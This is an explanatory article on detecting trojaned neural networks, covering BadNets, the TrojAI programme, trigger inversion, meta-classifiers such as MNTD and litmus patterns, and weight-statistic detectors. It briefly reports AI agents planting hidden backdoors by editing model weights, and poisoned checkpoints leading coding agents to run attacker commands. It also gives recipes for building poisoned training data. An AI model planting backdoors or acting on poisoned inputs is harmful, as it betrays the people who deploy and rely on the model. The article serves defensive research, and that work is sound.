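# Meta-classifiers and weight analysis for detecting trojaned neural networks

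## Trojaned networks and the task of judging a whole model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network gives good answers on example data. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it does what the attacker wants. Training a good network takes more data and computing power than most people have, so they download finished ones or pay someone else to do the training. Whoever supplies the network can include a trojan, and the recipient has to decide whether to trust the network without being able to tell what it does by reading its weights. One family of detectors learns to make that decision from many other networks, some clean and some deliberately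 trojaned.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what became the standard example. They took a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs, and added to its training data doctored copies of the photographs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign. They labelled the doctored stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

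The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. Some trojans have no single target class. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a trigger made a digit recogniser answer each digit with the next one up. The trigger also doesn't have to look out of place. *TrojAI*, a page about trojan research at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

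A buyer would normally test a network on images that were not used in training. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test covers only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. A trojan may not reduce accuracy on these images. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a flower as the trigger, the trojaned network scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly higher than the network without a trojan. The buyer cannot test for the trigger without knowing what it is. Retraining the network for a new task may not remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

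### How a trojan gets in

Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, which is still the most common way to insert a trojan, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI. An attacker who has the finished network can also change its weights directly. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents did this on request, changing as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. A third method is to hide the behaviour in the architecture, the layout of layers and operations that use the weights. TrojAI excluded architectural trojans because a buyer can compare the layout with the published design and ask about any difference.

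It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues write that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. They do not take this as a guarantee of safety. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security analysis by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

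### Data, inputs or the model itself

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, distinguish three levels at which a defender can look for a trojan. A dataset-level detector searches the training data for poisoned examples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, do this by grouping training examples according to the activity they produce inside the network. An input-level detector tries to catch inputs that carry a trigger while the network is in use. STRIP, for example, overlays an incoming image with other images and treats it as suspicious if the network's answer hardly varies, because a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture. A model-level detector classifies the whole trained network as clean or trojaned.

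People who download a network rarely get its training data, and the data would not help them if the attacker had edited the weights directly. Input-level detection leaves a suspect network in service and must catch every attack. TrojAI focused on model-level detection because many organisations acquire finished models and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

Some evidence suggests that a trojan leaves traces in a network. In their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They found these groups by comparing triggered images with clean ones, which is easy for someone who knows the trigger, but a detector has to find the traces without knowing it.

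The information a detector can use depends on its access to the network. With white-box access, the defender has the network's structure and all its weights. With black-box access, as Xu and colleagues use the term, the defender can only submit inputs and see the probability the network assigns to each class. Weight analysis looks for a trojan in the weights without running the network, so it needs white-box access. A detector that relies on the network's outputs can work with black-box access.

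Trigger inversion judges a model by searching for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a small patch is enough to push any image into a trojan's target class, whereas pushing every image into an ordinary class takes a much bigger change. For each class $t$, they look for a mask $m$ (which pixels to overwrite, and how strongly) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to put there) that minimise $\ell(t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))) + \lambda|m|$ over a set of clean images $x$. Here $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the image with the patch on it, $f$ is the network's output, $\ell$ measures how far that output is from $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. This yields one candidate trigger per class, and if one is abnormally small compared with the rest, the method declares the network trojaned. It separated all six of their trojaned networks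 from the matching clean ones. However, the search is slow, taking 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. It also assumes that one target class stands out, and Xu and colleagues point out that a trojan that shifts every class to another one breaks that assumption. Even so, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

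### Learning the difference from examples

Trigger inversion compares the classes within a single network. The other main approach uses a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are trained models, to compare the network with other networks.

The idea began in research on industrial espionage. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) asked whether a competitor who buys a speech recogniser could work out what was special about its training data. In their procedure, the competitor chooses a yes-or-no property, such as "all the speakers had an Indian English accent", assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without, and trains a model on each. The competitor then turns each model into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe it, labels each vector by whether the model's training set had the property, and trains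 an ordinary classifier on the labelled vectors. Given the vectors of an unfamiliar model, the classifier predicts whether its training data had the property.

In the accent experiment, the numbers came from the recogniser's internal description of each speech sound, and the first meta-classifier labelled 922 of 1,016 test vectors correctly (91%). Ateniese and colleagues then kept only the five sounds that differed most between models with and without Indian speakers, which raised accuracy to 97% (306 of 314) and shrank the decision tree that did the classifying from more than 811 nodes to 21. In a second experiment, they trained 70 classifiers of internet traffic, half on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic with none to Google. The meta-classifier labelled about 96% of vectors correctly.

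These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. They are calculated over vectors, and each model contributes many vectors, so they are not the share of whole models that the meta-classifier got right. Ateniese and colleagues also deliberately made the training sets strongly biased, and a real product would be unlikely to use such data. The experiments do show that a property of the training data that nobody meant the model to record can be recovered from the model's parameters.

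For trojan detection, the property is whether the network contains a trojan. In the general scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, the defender trains shadow models $f_1, \dots, f_m$, some clean and some deliberately trojaned, and gives each a label $b_i$. A feature function $\mathcal{F}$ turns each model into a vector, and the meta-classifier learns from the pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$. To judge a suspect network, the defender computes $\mathcal{F}(f_{\text{target}})$ and gives it to the meta-classifier, without having to find the trigger.

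Two main choices remain. The first, $\mathcal{F}$, can record the network's outputs on selected inputs, which requires only black-box access, or it can record statistics of the weights or the weights themselves. The second is the reference population, the set of labelled networks from which the detector learns. The detector may miss a trojan unlike any in that set. Sets of networks are also needed in *weight space learning*, a wider field that treats trained networks as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers the field's collections of networks, or "model zoos". *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports that most evaluations in the field still use small networks very different from those people deploy, and it adds several new zoos, including one of trojaned image classifiers.

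### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that a network contains a trojan. Researchers grade these scores in two common ways, which can give very different results.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters. Cross-entropy, by contrast, treats the score $p$ as a real probability. The penalty is $-\ln p$ if the network is trojaned and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is clean, averaged over all the networks, and lower is better. Suppose two detectors score the same five networks:

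| Network | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trojaned | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | trojaned | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | clean | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 4 | clean | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 5 | clean | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| AUC | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Cross-entropy | | 1.95 | 0.41 |

There are six ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. Detector A scores the trojaned network higher in all six pairs, so its AUC is perfect. Detector B does so in five, failing only on the pair of networks 2 and 3. But A gives every network a probability close to 1 of being trojaned, and its cross-entropy is nearly three times the 0.69 that a detector would get by giving every network 0.5. A therefore ranks the networks well, but its scores are very badly calibrated and do not work as probabilities.

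Which of the two is better depends on the use. A makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 0.975, but finding that cut-off requires labelled networks similar to the suspect one. Without them, someone with a single downloaded model and a score of 0.96 would draw the wrong conclusion. A high AUC therefore shows that the scores contain information about trojans, but not whether anyone can act on a single score.

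### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on model-level detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in February 2019 and began in 2020. It aimed to develop software that inspects a finished AI model and detects trojans before deployment. A 2022 extension added more kinds of AI and a second goal of removing trojans. The final report is dated January 2026.

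The programme ran in rounds. In each round, a test team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained a new set of networks, some with trojans, and divided the detection sets into as many as three parts. Everyone received the training part, with labels, but NIST kept the test part on its own machines. Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on the withheld networks without an internet connection, posting the results on a public leaderboard. Because the teams had no access to these networks, their software had to detect trojans without a researcher inspecting suspicious models by hand. However, teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could improve their test scores by trial and error. NIST could use the third part, a holdout set, to check for this.

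The test team made 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned. They ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and covered images, text, cybersecurity and game-playing agents. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy and ran into a milder version of detector A's problem. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors' probabilities were usually on the correct side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and that teams spent a lot of time adjusting them. Some teams clipped their scores away from 0 and 1 to avoid the enormous penalty for a confident mistake. The programme eventually switched to AUC.

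False alarms were a persistent difficulty. A network that keeps mistaking one class for another may be trojaned or just badly trained, and ordinary training can also produce trigger-like weaknesses with no attacker involved (natural trojans). The test team tried to limit this confusion by making its networks as accurate and robust as it reasonably could, but the detection teams still had to build filters against false positives. The programme also deliberately made the task harder by supplying fewer networks for training. The first round, in June 2020, came with 1,000 labelled networks, but some later rounds supplied only one clean and one trojaned network, which gives a meta-classifier very little to learn from.

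## Classifying a network by its answers to learned queries

A trojaned network that behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs may still respond differently to inputs no user would submit, such as a grey square with a few smudges. In 2019 two research groups built detectors to exploit this possible difference. Each searched for a few artificial inputs, or learned queries, on which clean and trojaned networks give different outputs, and trained a meta-classifier to tell the networks apart by those outputs. Xu and colleagues called their method Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, named their queries after the litmus test because they wanted the same few patterns to work on every network.

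### Shadow models with random trojans

A meta-classifier needs trojaned networks to learn from, but the defender doesn't know what sort of trojan the attacker has used. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their shadow models on a very wide assortment of trojans, an approach they call jumbo learning. They write a trojan as a rule that turns a clean input $x$ into a triggered input $x'$ with a new label $y'$:

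$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. The pattern $t$ holds the trigger's pixel values, $\alpha$ is its transparency, and $y_t$ is the target class. The trigger changes only the pixels inside the mask, replacing each with a mixture of its old value and the pattern's value. Suppose a covered pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern's value there is 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the trigger overwrites the pixel with 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the result is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, a change that is hard to notice by eye.

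A small mask with $\alpha = 0$ gives a sticker, like the yellow square on the stop sign. A mask over the whole image with a high $\alpha$ blends in a faint pattern. The formula also works for other kinds of data, such as sound recordings, where the mask picks out a stretch of time. Trigger inversion also uses a mask and a pattern, but it searches for them in the suspect network, whereas jumbo learning draws them at random.

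To make one trojaned shadow model, the defender draws a mask, a pattern, a transparency, a target class and a poisoning share $p$. The defender then copies a share $p$ of the clean training examples, applies the formula to the copies, adds them to the training set and trains a network on the result. Repeating this gives a collection of networks that each contain a different trojan. For images, Xu and colleagues used a mask over the whole picture a fifth of the time, and otherwise a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels in a random place. The pattern's pixels were random, and $p$ could be anything from 5% to 50%. The clean shadow models differed from one another only in their random starting weights. (A variant that learned from clean models alone worked on some tasks and did worse than guessing on others.)

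The formula covers only trojans that send every triggered input to a single target class, and it can't describe a trigger that bends the image or takes a different form in each picture. The shadow models also all get their trojans from poisoned data, never from direct changes to the weights. Xu and colleagues hoped that enough variety within the formula would teach the meta-classifier to generalize beyond it, and it did well in their own tests on several trojans outside the formula.

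### Ten queries and a hundred numbers

To turn a network $f_i$ into a vector, MNTD submits the same $k$ queries to every network and joins the outputs end to end:

$$\mathcal{F}(f_i) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\;\|\;f_i(x_2)\;\|\;\dots\;\|\;f_i(x_k)\,\big]$$

A network that chooses among $c$ classes returns $c$ scores for each query, so $k$ queries give a vector of $ck$ values. This vector is the meta-classifier's only input. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so the vector has $10 \times 10 = 100$ values for a digit recogniser, which has ten classes, and ten values for another of their networks, which has only one output. The meta-classifier is a small neural network with two fully connected layers. It turns the vector into a single score, which is higher for networks that look trojaned.

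The simplest choice would be to fix ten random queries and train only the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues found that this worked moderately well. But most random queries reveal little, so they tuned the queries as well, with a technique similar to one that Oh and colleagues had used to infer the structure of black-box networks. The queries start as random noise, and training then adjusts the query set $X$ and the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$ together:

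$$\min_{\theta,\;X=\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{F}(f_i);\theta),\,b_i\big)$$

$b_i$ is 1 for a trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The classifier is trained in the usual way, except that training also adjusts the pixels of the queries. Ten queries of 28×28 pixels add 7,840 trainable parameters.

Tuning requires access to the inside of the shadow models. To improve a query $x_j$, the defender has to know how the loss would change if each of its pixels became slightly brighter. For one shadow model, the chain rule splits this into two factors:

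$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i(x_j)}\cdot\frac{\partial f_i(x_j)}{\partial x_j}$$

The first factor depends on how the meta-classifier uses the outputs. The second measures how the shadow model's outputs respond to each pixel. The standard way to compute it is to work backwards through the model's layers, which requires the model's weights. The defender has these weights because they trained the shadow models. After tuning, the queries are ten fixed images. To judge a suspect network, the defender submits them, records the class scores and runs the meta-classifier, which takes a few milliseconds in total. This requires no gradients through the suspect network, so black-box access is enough.

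Text queries can't be tuned directly by gradient descent, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. For a classifier of film reviews, Xu and colleagues therefore tuned the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language network converts words into. These queries can't be typed as text, so the defender must be able to feed numbers in after the network's embedding layer, and the test is no longer fully black-box.

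When Xu and colleagues used random queries instead of tuned ones, the AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

### Results on five kinds of data

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), spoken commands, household and business electricity use, and film reviews. They gave the attacker half of each training set and the defender a separate 2%. For testing, they trained 256 trojaned networks for each type of trojan and 256 clean networks for each task.

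The table compares the AUCs of MNTD, Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, STRIP and Spectral Signatures. Spectral Signatures gives each training example a suspicion score. "Patch" trojans overwrite part of the input, and "blend" trojans mix a faint pattern into all of it.

| Task | Trojan | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
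| Digits | patch | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Digits | blend | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | ≤0.50 | 0.66 |
| Photographs | patch | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Photographs | blend | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Speech | patch | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | ≤0.50 | 0.90 |
| Speech | blend | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | ≤0.50 | 0.86 |
| Electricity | patch | 0.98 | n/a | 0.56 | 0.57 | ≤0.50 |
| Electricity | blend | 1.00 | n/a | 0.93 | ≤0.50 | ≤0.50 |
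| Film reviews | added phrase | 0.89 | n/a | 0.88 | 0.96 | n/a |

MNTD averaged 0.97 and came first or joint first everywhere except on the film reviews. Its margins over Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and STRIP mean less than they seem to, because those methods were built to judge data or inputs, and Xu and colleagues had to convert their scores into a verdict on the whole network. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to Spectral Signatures and STRIP. But Spectral Signatures won on the film reviews with the help of the poisoned training data, which MNTD never saw. Neural Cleanse, the closest to MNTD in purpose, did well on digits and speech but little better than guessing on photographs, and it cannot handle tasks with only two classes.

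The networks in these tests were small, and some were inaccurate. The clean photograph classifiers under test were right 61% of the time, and the defender's clean shadow models, trained on far less data, only 39%. Impressively, the meta-classifier learned from these weak shadow models and could still judge the more accurate models under test. But people rarely download photograph classifiers as inaccurate as these, and the experiment doesn't show how well the meta-classifier would judge a well-trained one.

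### Universal litmus patterns

Kolouri and colleagues' method has the same core. They start from $N$ networks $f_n$ with labels $c_n$ (clean or trojaned) and look for $M$ patterns $z_m$ and a classifier $h$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n} L\big(h(v_n),\,c_n\big) + \lambda\sum_{m}\mathrm{TV}(z_m)$$

where $v_n$ is the list of numbers that a pooling function $g$ makes from the outputs of network $f_n$ on all the patterns.

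The first sum is the classification loss, as in MNTD. The second is a total-variation penalty, $\mathrm{TV}$, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in each pattern. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. The penalty therefore favours smooth patterns over speckled ones, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

For $g$, Kolouri and colleagues joined the outputs end to end, as Xu and colleagues did, so a network with $K$ classes gives $KM$ numbers. They also tried averaging each class's score over the patterns, or keeping only its highest score, which leaves $K$ numbers, but neither did better than joining the outputs. Their classifier $h$ is simpler than MNTD's because it has no hidden layer. It is a softmax classifier, which turns weighted sums of the numbers into probabilities.

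The researchers wanted the patterns to work on networks of different designs, so while tuning the patterns they applied dropout to the networks, switching off some of their units at random. The patterns thus had to work on many slightly damaged versions of each network. Dropout took the place of the shifted and flipped copies usually used to get this kind of robustness with images, since a network can't be shifted or flipped.

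Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,800 networks on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 4,000 on German traffic signs (2,000 each of the VGG and ResNet designs) and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Half of the networks were trojaned. Each trojan made the network classify images from one source class as one target class when a small patch was present. Ten patches were used in the networks that trained the detector and ten others in the networks that tested it, so the detector could not succeed just by memorising patches. For the traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the test also used new pairs of source and target classes.

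As a baseline, they replaced the learned patterns with images of random noise and trained only the classifier. They also built a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which knew the size of the trigger and tried every pair of classes. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset and network design | 1 noise image | 10 noise images | Simplified Neural Cleanse | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
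| MNIST (VGG) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (VGG) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs (ResNet) | 0.56 | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet) | 0.61 | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The main AUC results are near 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.96 on traffic signs with ResNet networks. VGG networks reached only 0.90 on traffic signs. One learned pattern was usually not enough. On the ResNet traffic-sign networks, a single learned pattern did no better than noise, and using five raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.96.

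These tests were easier than Xu and colleagues' in one respect. Kolouri and colleagues trained the reference and test networks on the same images in the same way, whereas Xu and colleagues trained MNTD's shadow models on a separate, much smaller set of data.

All these trojans came from heavy poisoning, with one poisoned image for every two clean ones. Lighter poisoning should make a trojan harder to detect, so Kolouri and colleagues trained more MNIST networks with poisoned-to-clean ratios of 25%, 12%, 5% and 1%. At 1%, five litmus patterns still scored above 95%, while five noise images dropped to almost 60%.

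### What the queries may be picking up

Neither group knows exactly what its queries detect. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that a trojaned network has learned to treat the trigger as a key feature of some class, and that tuning turns each pattern into a collage of many possible triggers. A network trained with any similar trigger would react to that pattern. Xu and colleagues printed some of their tuned digit queries and saw small local patterns, which they attributed to the small patches in most of their shadow models. When they tuned queries on clean models alone, the queries looked more like whole digits.

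The collage can't contain every possible trigger, because a 5×5 patch of black and white pixels can take about 33 million forms. The test triggers were also not among those used to train the queries. A query might still contain something close enough to the trigger to cause a partial reaction. Or perhaps training on any small patch makes a network more sensitive to small, sharp details in general, so the query needn't resemble the trigger at all.

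The queries may instead detect a side effect of poisoning. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and $p$ is 50%. Jumbo learning then adds one mislabelled copy for every two clean examples. All the copies are labelled as the target class, so its share of the training set rises from 10% to 40%. A network trained on such imbalanced data might favour that class whenever the input is meaningless. A meta-classifier could learn to detect this bias without learning anything about triggers, and it would then miss trojans from an attacker who avoided creating the bias.

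The noise baseline partly fits the explanation that trojaned networks are biased towards the target class. On MNIST, one random image was enough to separate heavily poisoned networks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94, but noise lost most of this power when the poisoning fell to 1%. The litmus patterns still worked at 1%, so the responses to them must have reflected something else as well. Xu and colleagues' detector also caught trojans that shift every class to the next one, which don't favour any class. The bias is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A control group of clean networks trained on equally lopsided data would show how much of the detectors' success comes from it.

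### One pixel at a time

Later methods changed how the queries are made. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, did not learn any queries. They start with a plain image, usually black, and change one pixel at a time. For every pixel position $(i,j)$ they try all the brightness values $v$ and record the highest probability that the network ever gives to each class $k$:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v}\; p(y=k \mid I_{i,j,v})$$

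where $I_{i,j,v}$ is the plain image with that one pixel set to $v$. The result is one picture per class, which shows where a single pixel can push the network towards that class. The stack of pictures is the network's signature, and an ordinary image classifier learns to sort signatures into clean and trojaned. The method needs only black-box access, but a great deal of it. A digit recogniser with 28×28 inputs and 256 brightness levels requires about 200,000 queries, against MNTD's ten.

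Huang, Peng and colleagues trained their detector on 300 clean networks and 300 trojaned ones with random patches as triggers. They tested it on another 300 clean networks and 300 trojaned ones with small pictures of clothing as triggers. For ImageNet, they used 100 of each. The detector correctly classified 95.7% of the networks on MNIST, 94.6% on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), 88.5% on traffic signs and 88.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Neural Cleanse classified between 54% and 63% correctly on the same four datasets.

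It could also learn from few examples, reaching about 95% on MNIST with 25 networks of each kind. Huang, Peng and colleagues also treated each class's picture as a separate training example, which multiplies the number of examples by the number of classes. This let them reach 97% on traffic signs with 100 networks of each kind.

The signatures may also help explain what the learned queries detect. When Huang, Peng and colleagues averaged the signatures of many networks, the trojaned ones had higher peaks on every dataset: 0.33 against 0.27 on MNIST, 0.08 against 0.03 on traffic signs, and 0.90 against 0.07 on ImageNet. A single pixel on a black background could push a trojaned network further towards some class than it could push a clean one, even though none of those pixels was the trigger. This supports the idea that a trojan makes a network unusually sensitive to small details, at least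 when the trigger is a small patch.

### Queries fitted to the suspect network

With MNTD and the litmus patterns, every network receives the same images. BPROM, introduced in *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), instead fits the queries to each network separately. It uses visual prompting, which adapts a trained classifier to a new task without changing its weights. For example, to make a network trained on everyday photographs recognise digits, one shrinks each digit, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels and tunes the border until the network's old classes correspond to the new labels.

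They expect a trojaned network to be harder to reuse in this way. Because the trigger can move any image into the target class, that class touches all the others in the network's internal map of images. This distorts the map in a way that a border of pixels can't easily correct. In one of their experiments with blended triggers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new task was 53% when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, and 40% with 20% poisoned.

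The rest of BPROM follows the MNTD scheme. The defender trains shadow models, learns a border for each, submits a set of bordered images, concatenates the outputs and trains a meta-classifier on the result. The defender can use gradients to tune the border for the shadow models, but for the suspect network has to submit many candidate borders and keep improving on the ones that work best. The test stays black-box, but each suspect network requires a new search.

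Huang, Chen and colleagues needed only about 20 shadow models for BPROM, and the trojaned ones could all have the same simple type of trojan. They tested BPROM on eight types of attack, with 30 clean and 30 trojaned ResNet18 networks. The average AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on traffic signs. For ResNet18 networks on Tiny-ImageNet, the paper reports an average of 0.899 in its text but 0.979 in its table.

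BPROM doesn't detect all trojans well, though. With blended triggers and 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the trojan worked 99.6% of the time, but BPROM's AUC was only 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Huang, Chen and colleagues also say that BPROM is less reliable against trojans that have a different target for each class, because such trojans don't distort the map in the same way.

They report that BPROM beats MNTD on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 1.00 for both patch and blended trojans against MNTD's 0.92 and 0.955. But the MNTD figures match those Xu and colleagues published for their own small networks, so they appear to be quoted from there. It isn't clear how MNTD would have done on the ResNet18 networks that BPROM was tested on.

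### How MNTD has fared since

MNTD has not performed well as a ready-made detector for other people's networks. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compared it with their own method on five image datasets. For each dataset they trained 160 clean networks and 160 trojaned ones, using eight types of attack. The jumbo formula can't express some of the triggers, including one that bends the image and one that changes from picture to picture. When the trojans had a single target class, MNTD classified ResNet18 networks correctly 58.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on MNIST, its accuracy was 57.4%.

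For trojans with a different target for each class, MNTD was right only 23.8% of the time, although Xu and colleagues had reported AUCs above 0.98 for this type. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1% in the same test. Calling every network clean would have scored 50%, and reversing all of MNTD's verdicts would have scored 76.2%. The two detectors' low scores suggest either that the outputs still contained information about the trojans but the detectors' verdicts were reversed, or that something in the test set-up was unusual.

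Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that MNTD and the litmus patterns do well on known attacks but fail on new ones. That is plausible, but they measured accuracy, which depends on the detector's cut-off, while the original papers mostly reported AUC, which doesn't. A badly placed cut-off could explain some of the gap between 58% and 97%. The cause hardly matters to someone with one suspect network and no labelled examples like it, since the verdict would be unreliable either way.

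MNTD did no better with self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images to describe a picture as a list of features. Other people then build classifiers on top of these encoders, and the classifiers inherit any trojan the encoder contains. In *TrojanDec*, Liu, Wang and Jia (2025) joined trojaned encoders to three different classifiers and ran MNTD on the combinations, with a detection accuracy between 50.5% and 55.7%. Xu and colleagues hadn't designed MNTD for encoders, and Neural Cleanse failed on the same combinations.

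These two tests make it doubtful that jumbo learning produces enough variety to cover the attacks and networks that came later. They don't cast doubt on the finding that ten well-chosen queries can separate clean and trojaned networks that resemble the shadow models, because neither test repeats the original experiment. *ArcGen* (2025) groups MNTD and the litmus patterns together as detectors that examine a network's outputs on optimised queries, and aims to make such detectors work on network architectures that were missing from their training.

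## Statistics and spectra of the weights

MNTD and the litmus patterns can detect a trojan only if it affects the network's outputs on the chosen inputs. Weight analysis doesn't depend on that choice because it needs no images, text or guess about the trigger.

A trojan should leave some trace in the weights because the network has learned an extra behavior. Some neurons have to respond to the trigger, and later layers have to let that response override the rest of the input. Reese and colleagues expect this to involve both local changes in particular neurons and small changes spread over many layers.

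Two clean networks that start training from different random weights end up with different values for almost every weight, so comparing them weight by weight reveals little. Detectors therefore reduce each layer to a few statistics that vary less between clean networks, and a meta-classifier learns which of these shift when a network has a trojan.

### Moments, norms and singular values

The simplest statistics treat a layer's weights as a list of numbers and include the minimum, maximum, mean $\mu$, median and standard deviation $\sigma$. Skewness, the average of $((w-\mu)/\sigma)^3$ over the weights $w$, shows whether one tail of the distribution is longer than the other. Kurtosis, the average of $((w-\mu)/\sigma)^4$, grows when a few weights are far larger than the rest.

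Kurtosis can pick up changes that barely affect the standard deviation. Suppose 10,000 weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a kurtosis of 3. If an attacker sets ten of them to 10, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.05, but the kurtosis rises to almost 11. Kurtosis could therefore reveal a trojan that works through a handful of strong weights, but it might miss one that makes a few small changes, like some of those that Faisal's AI agents planted.

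Norms measure the overall size of a weight matrix $A$. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, so large weights count for more. Some detectors also sort the weights into a histogram and calculate its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of weights in bin $i$. A layer has low entropy when most of its weights fall into a few bins.

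These statistics would all stay the same if someone shuffled the weights within a layer, even though the shuffling would break the network. But singular values depend on how the weights are arranged. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the stretching factors. Their sum is the nuclear norm, and the largest divided by the smallest is the condition number. A detector can use the largest few singular values directly, or it can describe the distribution of the whole set, often called the spectrum, with the same statistics as before.

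Stable rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over the different directions:

$$\text{stable rank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the singular values are the diagonal entries. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,2,2,2)$ stretches all four directions equally, and its stable rank is $16/4 = 4$. Doubling the first entry gives $\mathrm{diag}(4,2,2,2)$, with a stable rank of $28/16 = 1.75$. The ordinary rank, which counts the directions that the matrix doesn't flatten to zero, is 4 for both. If a trojan strengthens the single direction that leads from the trigger to the target class, the stable rank should fall even though the ordinary rank stays the same.

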